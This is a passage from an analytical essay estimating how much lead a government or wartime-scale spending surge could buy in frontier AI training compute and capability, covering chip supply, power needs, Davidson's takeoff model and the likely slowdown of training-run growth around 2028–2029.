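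The 27-million-chip run also depends on giving every chip to one job for 100 days. During that time, the project could not run experiments, and American companies could not use the pooled chips to serve customers. If the project used half of the chips for the run, it would get about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would put the run five months ahead of the fivefold trend.

### Prices and trial runs

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they ignored the effect of the project's own demand on chip prices, which could be large. The first year's hardware budget is $195 billion. If chips make up half of that, the project would add about $98 billion to a world market that was worth $196 billion in 2025, raising spending by half. If chipmakers could raise output only 20 percent above their existing plans at such short notice, prices would rise by a quarter, and the project and private buyers would each get a fifth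 fewer chips than they had budgeted for.

Even without a national project, *AI 2027* expects competition for chips to limit the gain in computing per dollar to 1.2× in 2027. It also expects memory and advanced packaging to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65× a year. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the same two bottlenecks. Supply limits affect every part of a data center to some degree. As *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out, a buyer can spend $2 trillion a year only if suppliers are producing $2 trillion worth of components.

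A DX rating would let the project avoid bidding for chips, because Nvidia would have to fill the project's orders first. But those chips would otherwise have gone to Microsoft, Meta and other American buyers, so the rating would mostly be another form of consolidation, applied to new chips instead of installed ones. It would also not directly bind factories in Taiwan.

Before a very large run, engineers do smaller ones to find faults that appear only at scale. Berg and Ho cite these trial runs as a reason for doubt and note that GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI expected. Their headline run is over 400 times the size of Grok 3, so a cautious team would want at least two runs in between.

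The project could run its trials while it was still buying chips, which weakens this objection. The chips bought in the first year would provide a quarter of the final computing power and could perform 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 65 times the compute used to train Grok 3. The final run would be only four to seven times larger than that. However, the schedule has little slack. A failed trial that delayed the project by six months would erase at least half of its lead over the fivefold trend.

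Moving data between the chips could be harder to solve. The headline run is ten times what Epoch AI considers the efficient limit for a three-month run with existing technology. Berg and Ho say power is the only physical bottleneck they considered. Faster networks and changes to the training method could raise the limit, but a larger budget alone would not.

### Eighteen gigawatts instead of seven

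Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Their footnote assumes a server of eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, a tenth more for cooling and other overheads, and chips that become 40 percent more efficient each year. It also includes the 40 percent utilization, apparently as if the chips drew only 40 percent of their full power. But utilization measures useful arithmetic, and a chip that is waiting for data still draws a good deal of electricity. Without that factor the answer is about 18.5 gigawatts, which agrees much better with other evidence:

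| Basis | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 0.27 kilowatts | 7.4 gigawatts |
| AI 2027, world stock at the end of 2027 | 0.62 kilowatts | 17 gigawatts |
| Berg and Ho, chips at full power | 0.69 kilowatts | 18.5 gigawatts |
| Colossus 2 in June 2026, without cooling | 0.85 kilowatts | 23 gigawatts |
| Situational Awareness | 1 kilowatt | 27 gigawatts |

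The correction changes Berg and Ho's conclusion about a single site. They found that 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas plants would open in 2027, enough to supply 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. Their alternative was to enlarge a planned site in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and requisition power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry in an emergency. At 7.4 gigawatts, this would take 2 or 3 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, it would take about 10 percent of Texas's or 29 percent of Pennsylvania's, enough that residents would certainly notice.

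The project could easily afford the power plants. Berg and Ho price 7.4 gigawatts of gas plants at about $8 billion, so 18.5 gigawatts would cost around $20 billion, less than 3 percent of the project's budget. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the United States has enough gas even for a 100-gigawatt cluster. He estimates that 40 rigs could drill the wells in under a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion and take two years to build. He considers the turbines a harder problem than the gas, and blames most of the delay on permits and climate commitments.

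The project could draw this power at many sites instead of one. According to Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026. Companies spread that capacity over many campuses, and the chips they install there already have electricity. A government that pooled those chips where they stood would need few new power plants, though it would depend heavily on fast connections between sites. Meta's Hyperion, the largest campus that Epoch AI projects for January 2028, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, so the project's 27 million would fill about seven campuses of that size.

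### The estimate with late-2026 figures

The five hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 is more than three times the project's annual budget. SemiAnalysis estimates that the whole industry's AI spending is a little over $1 trillion, according to Stock Alarm. If the US government now spent the same share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak, about $255 billion a year, it would increase that total by roughly a quarter.

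The first route also gives an estimate for a project that spends at this rate from 2027 to 2029. Computing power at Colossus 2 and Abilene has cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings, so the first year's spending would buy about 8 million H100-equivalents. If price-performance grows 1.49× a year, three years of spending would buy 39 million. A 100-day training run on all of them at the end of 2029 would use 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

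By then the trend from Grok 3 reaches 3.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP if compute grows fourfold a year and 1.2 × 10³⁰ if it grows fivefold. The project's run would be between a quarter and two thirds of the trend value. Private companies may well fall short of the trend too, because their spending is unlikely to keep growing fast enough. But if the trend held, an Apollo-sized budget would no longer buy any lead, though in 2025 it seemed to buy one of about a year.

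The second route has changed even more. Epoch AI recorded sales of about 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2023 to 2025. If sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will have sold another 40 million in 2026. The 30 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis reports would power 35 million at Colossus 2's rate of power use, so the two estimates roughly agree. The hyperscalers' 71 percent of the total would be around 40 million, though some of these are abroad and others are not yet installed.

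Private companies have therefore probably passed, a year early, the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected the country to have at the end of 2027. Enough chips exist for a training run 400 times the size of Grok 4's, but no single company controls them all.

### A private forecast of nearly the same size

AI 2027, written three months before the Epoch AI estimate, forecasts that a single company will approach the scale of the national project on its own. It has the leading laboratory finishing a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in March 2027, then adding 1 × 10²⁸ by August and another 1 × 10²⁸ by December. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Doubling them for 8-bit, as Berg and Ho did, gives a total of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The national project's headline run is 2.5 times as large, a lead of about seven months if training compute grows fivefold a year.

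The gap is small because the company in AI 2027 has a large share of the world's computing power. Its share rises from about 5 percent in 2024 to between 15 and 20 percent at the end of 2027. That is 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, compared with 27 million for the national project. The company also trains for 21 months in total instead of 100 days, which makes up for using only 20 to 36 percent of its chips for training.

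So far the forecast has been too low on spending and too high on the size of training runs. AI 2027 predicted $600 billion of AI data center spending in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but the industry seems to have reached $1 trillion in 2026. It predicted 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026, while the sales trend suggests about 60 million. It also predicted a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, which is eight times the largest on public record, though laboratories may have larger runs that they have not disclosed.

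### What a state could still add

A government can make competitors work together, which a private company cannot easily do with money. Merging the five leading laboratories at the end of 2025 would have produced one with 3.5 times OpenAI's computing power. Pooling everything the hyperscalers held would have raised that to roughly 5 to 7 times OpenAI's. The 4 to 5 times that Berg and Ho assumed is within this range, and consolidation is still worth about a year. This advantage will shrink if the leading laboratories keep growing faster than the industry, because a company with 20 percent of the world's chips has less to gain from a merger than one with 10 percent.

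The government might be able to rent chips instead of seizing them. Renting a quarter of the hyperscalers' chips, about 10 million H100-equivalents, for 100 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each would cost $36 billion to $72 billion, less than a third of one year's Apollo-sized budget. A training run on these chips would use about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If it ended in March 2027, it would be 1.0 to 1.3 years ahead of the fivefold trend.

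The real price would be higher, since the owners have promised most of this capacity to paying customers. Engineers would also have to make chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon work together across many sites, or use only one kind. Still, renting would cost far less than building and would avoid the roughly two years it takes to build a gigawatt site.

Public money could do more in chip manufacturing, where private buyers hesitate. Aschenbrenner reports in Situational Awareness that a large TSMC plant costs about $20 billion and that TSMC was planning for AI demand to grow only 50 percent a year. He thinks the industry would need dozens of such plants, plus matching memory and packaging capacity, which could cost more than $1 trillion in total. A government could promise to buy the output and bear the risk that demand never appears, but the first new plants would take four or five years to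 make a difference.

The government could also step in if investors lost confidence. While companies are spending $1 trillion a year, another $255 billion is a modest addition. If a market crash halved their spending, the same sum would replace about half of what was lost, and the government would buy from suppliers with spare capacity and rent idle chips from their owners.

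## How many years of progress the largest surge could buy

An Apollo-sized budget would add only about a quarter to what the AI industry already spends, so a surge that caused a jump would have to be much larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. Doubling that is close to the most that private finance could fund in a year. Spending five times as much would take 11.5 percent of US GDP, nearly the share that defense took in 1941, and spending seventeen times as much would take 40 percent, nearly defense's share in 1944.

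### Three surges

The table below starts from the computing power that $730 billion a year buys now. It assumes that spending rises once to the new level and stays there, and that the largest training run grows in proportion to the computing power bought each year.

Prices rise with the cube root of spending, so eight times the money doubles prices and buys four times the computing power. This is a steeper price rise than in 2023, when spending on chips rose almost sixfold and computing became about 50 percent more expensive than on its usual trend, compared with the 80 percent the cube root would give. But AI has since grown from a small customer of the chip plants to a very large one.

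The delay is two years for a doubling, about the time needed to build a gigawatt site. It is three years for a fivefold rise, which would also need upgraded chip plants, and four years for the wartime share, which would need new plants. There is little spare capacity to shorten these delays. 龙, in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thinks every company now wants twice the computing power it had planned for. Pichai called it extremely difficult for a customer to secure capacity for 2027.

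Performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year while the backer waits. Two rows also show the result if the largest run gets five times its usual share of computing power, for example if a laboratory raises one run from 10 to 50 percent of its research compute. A negative lead means the run is behind.

| | Double | Five times | Wartime share (17 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a year | $1.5 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $12.7 trillion |
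| Share of US GDP | 4.6% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Rise in prices | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.6× |
| Extra computing power after the price rise | 1.6× | 2.9× | 6.6× |
| Delay | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Gain from better chips | 2.2× | 3.3× | 4.9× |
| **Rise in the largest run** | **3.5×** | **9.7×** | **33×** |
| Rise on the fivefold trend | 25× | 125× | 625× |
| Lead over the fivefold trend | −1.2 years | −1.6 years | −1.8 years |
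| The same, with a larger share for one run | −0.2 years | −0.6 years | −0.8 years |
| Lead over price-performance alone | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| The same, with a larger share for one run | 5.2 years | 6.7 years | 8.8 years |

None of the three surges keeps up with the fivefold trend, and the largest ends up furthest behind. The cost of the largest run has been growing 3.5-fold a year, which would make it 150 times as high after four years, while a wartime economy would raise total spending only 17-fold. The trend has been so steep because the largest runs started as a tiny part of a big industry. The whole industry's spending cannot grow that fast, even in a surge.

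The wartime column is probably too generous as well. If the four companies buy about two thirds of the world's AI chips, the computing power bought in the fourth year alone would need almost 200 gigawatts at Colossus 2's rate of power use, even if chips become 40 percent more efficient every year. That is around two fifths of current US electricity production.

### Why speed matters more than size

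A developer that increases its compute tenfold in one year ends up with twice as much as the trend of fivefold annual growth would give it, which puts it five months ahead. If the same tenfold increase takes three years, compute grows only 2.15-fold a year. The trend rises 125-fold in that time, so the developer finishes more than a year and a half behind it.

One can calculate how soon a surge must arrive to stay ahead. If *q* is the extra computing power from the surge, leaving out better chips, then:

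**latest arrival, in years = ln(q) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 1.49)**

The wartime surge has a *q* of 6.6, so it would have to be in use within 1.6 years. If one run gets five times the share, *q* rises to 33 and the limit to 2.9 years. For the fivefold surge, the limit is 0.9 years, or 2.2 years with the larger share. Each additional year of delay shortens the lead by about nine months, because the trend advances by a year and better chips make up only three months of that.

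In the main estimate, the fivefold surge with a larger share for one run is 0.6 years behind the trend. The next table shows how this result changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|
| The computing power arrives after 1 year instead of 3 | 0.9 years |
| It arrives after 5 years | −2.1 years |
| Prices do not rise | −0.3 years |
| Prices rise twice as steeply (two-thirds power) | −0.9 years |
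| One run keeps its usual share | −1.6 years |
| A government also merges the leading laboratories (4.5×) | 0.3 years |
| The trend is 4× a year | −0.2 years |
| The trend is 6× a year | −0.8 years |

Delay and the share given to one training run matter most. Prices matter less, because the trend is so steep that even a 70 percent price increase reduces the gain by only four months.

A backer who wanted a lead would therefore start by pooling chips that are already running. Such pooling also produced most of the lead in Berg and Ho's estimate. New money could help keep that lead, but most of it would arrive too late to create one.

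### From compute to capability

AI progress comes from better methods as well as more compute, so a year of growth in compute does not by itself produce a year of progress in what AI can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining a model's results on many tests into one score, on a scale that puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Other models improved by 6 points a year.

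Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. This is twice the rate of improvement that Epoch AI has used elsewhere. If compute also grows fivefold, the frontier gains as much in a year as it would from 30 times the compute with unchanged methods. Assuming that equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points:

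**points gained = 14 × ln(extra compute) ÷ ln(30)**

Five times the compute adds 6.6 points, a little under half of a year's progress, and better methods supply the rest. Ten times the compute adds 9.5 points. Applied to the three surges, the formula gives these gains over a world in which spending stays flat:

| Surge | Gain, usual share for one run | Gain, five times the share |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 1.9 points (2 months of progress) | 8.5 points (7 months) |
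| Five times | 4.4 points (4 months) | 11.0 points (9 months) |
| Wartime share | 7.8 points (7 months) | 14.4 points (12 months) |

On this estimate, 40 percent of GDP and half of a laboratory's research compute yield about one year of capability progress. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was released ten months later and scored 162.5.

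The result depends on how much progress comes from better methods. If they cut the required compute to a third each year instead of a sixth, compute accounts for 8.3 of the 14 points. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a far higher figure. One of its reruns averages a 44-fold reduction per year, at which compute would account for only about 4 points. But that post measures how quickly later models match an old result with less compute, and matching an old result is easier than beating the best current one. A reasonable range for the wartime surge with a larger share is 9 to 18 points.

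xAI's models offer a rough test. Grok 3 used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 and scored 8.3 points higher, at 139.1. The formula predicts 11 points from the compute alone, and several months of better methods should have added more. Grok 4 then gained another 7.8 points with only about 10 percent more compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 with an estimated seventh of Grok 3's compute, so close to Grok 3 that the error ranges overlap. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points with less compute. The compute estimates are poor and the companies differ in skill, but all these comparisons suggest that the formula gives compute too much credit, at least for 2025.

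According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This was the biggest recent change in the pace of progress, and it didn't come from a jump in the largest training runs either, since the compute used in them grew no faster than before. More chips may have helped researchers find these methods and use them widely, but no one could have scheduled the discovery.

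A higher score also doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from the institute's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its index.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Argon scored above the trend on Google's internal capability index, and that the company credited more compute and more organizational investment. In July, Alphabet had said it was carrying out its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

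Outside tests confirm a large improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on its index, which uses a different scale from Epoch AI's. Seven months earlier, Google's previous model larger than its Flash class scored 30. The best Flash model scored 41.

But Argon's 53 points only matched GPT-6 Astra and beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol by one point. The jump brought Google level with the frontier, much as Grok 3 had brought xAI up to the trend in training compute. Argon also wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so part of its score may come from computing done while answering rather than during training. Public records contain no FLOP figure for Argon, and nobody outside Google can separate the effect of compute from that of the reorganization.

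Pichai told an interviewer that Google's cloud division was giving up short-term revenue so that the company's researchers could have more chips, and called staying at the frontier non-negotiable. Part of Argon's extra compute may therefore have come from a larger share of Google's existing chips, the same source that gives the quickest gains in the tables above. Argon is good evidence that a rich company can use compute to catch up after falling behind, but it only weakly suggests that the company could pull far ahead in the same way.

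### When the extra chips do research

All these estimates assume that methods improve at the usual rate. A surge could change that rate, because researchers need chips for experiments and increasingly use AI systems to design and run them.

If ten times as much computing for experiments doubled the speed at which methods improve, developers would get a 36-fold saving in a year instead of a sixfold one. The extra factor would be 6 after one year and 36 after two, while giving one training run ten times the compute yields a factor of 10 once. After about 15 months, chips used for experiments would therefore have yielded more than chips used for a larger run. The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure well.

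The researcher Tom Davidson built a model of this process in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the methods:

**effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of methods**

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* builds on Cotra's biological anchors report, which projected the same three factors. In Davidson's model, the factors affect each other, so each improvement in AI speeds up the next. As AI systems learn to do more tasks, they do more of the research on chips and methods and enlarge the economy that pays for the next training run.

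Davidson estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess is that the second needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports his estimate as about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. At the recent pace of 30-fold a year, effective compute would rise 10,000-fold in 2.7 years without any such feedback.

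In this model, a surge that quintupled compute would cover about a sixth of the distance on a logarithmic scale and save roughly six months. It could save more by bringing forward the date when AI systems do much of the research. Arithmetic speed also understates how much extra chips would help. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have better memory and faster connections.

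Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each round of improvement comes faster than the last if every doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of methods. If efficiency less than doubles, each round takes longer and the effect of the surge fades. The AI systems would also compete with their own experiments for chips, and some experiments take months however many researchers there are.

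Google's experience up to October 2026 suggests that the feedback was still weak. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automatic, but people remained involved. Pichai did describe a steep improvement inside the company, where developers' code output rose 30 percent and they had to undo about a third fewer changes in the four weeks after they got Argon. But faster programming speeds up research only to the extent that programming was slowing it down.

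Pichai also thinks a moderate shortage of chips is good for researchers because it pushes them toward more efficient methods. If he is right, a surge could make researchers look less hard for such methods even as it pays for more experiments. A laboratory that suddenly had many more chips might also use them on less promising ideas, because it had already funded the best ones. For a surge that started today, these diminishing returns look stronger than the feedback, so the estimates above are more likely to be too high than too low. That balance could change during a four-year project. Epoch AI's simulations suggest that its index would show a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

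### After the spending stops growing

A surge mostly brings forward spending that might have come anyway. At the hyperscalers' recent growth of 70 percent a year, spending would double in 1.3 years, reach five times its present level in three years and 17 times in a little over five. If a backer raised spending fivefold tomorrow and held it there, spending in late 2029 would be no higher than if the companies had kept growing at their old pace.

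Once spending has reached the most that backers will pay, it can grow only with the economy. If the economy grows 3 percent a year after inflation, the computing power bought each year grows 1.49 × 1.03, or 1.53-fold. Growth in the total stock of chips slows more gradually because recent purchases are large compared with the chips already installed. The world has about 60 million H100-equivalents and bought about 40 million of them in 2026. If spending stayed flat from now on and no chips wore out, the stock would double in 2027, then grow 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029, with annual growth continuing to fall toward 1.49-fold.

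Capabilities would slow less than compute growth. If methods still improved sixfold a year while compute grew 1.53-fold, the formula gives 9 points of progress a year instead of 14. Actual progress would probably be slower, because laboratories would also have fewer new chips for the experiments that produce better methods.

Longer lead times could make the slowdown come sooner. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of chips in about 2035, which implies that investment would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average, down from 2.2-fold. So far, though, spending growth at the leading laboratories has sped up. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

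If the fivefold trend continues, a three-month training run would pass 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in roughly the second half of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that this is the efficient maximum with existing technology. Better networks or training methods would have to raise that maximum for the trend to continue further.

The second limit is the supply of chips. A 100-day training run that keeps to the trend needs between 1 and 2 percent of the world's AI chips in December 2026. That share doubles every year if the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory that held a fifth of all chips and used half of them for one run would reach its limit during 2029. Running for nine months instead of 100 days could add more than a year.

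Money is the third limit, and it could stop growth at about the same time. If AI spending grew 70 percent a year after 2027, it would pass around 8 percent of GDP, the most that private investors could plausibly supply, in late 2028 or 2029. A government could fund further growth, but even if it spent a wartime share of GDP, it could sustain that pace for only about three more years.

Growth in the largest runs will therefore most likely fall below fivefold a year in 2028 or 2029. The slowdown could come a year earlier if data movement proves hard to improve or investors lose confidence, and later if a government steps in. If spending then grows only with the economy, the stock of chips should be growing about 1.6-fold a year by 2032. At that rate, the stock would take more than three years to grow as much as the largest training runs have recently grown in one.
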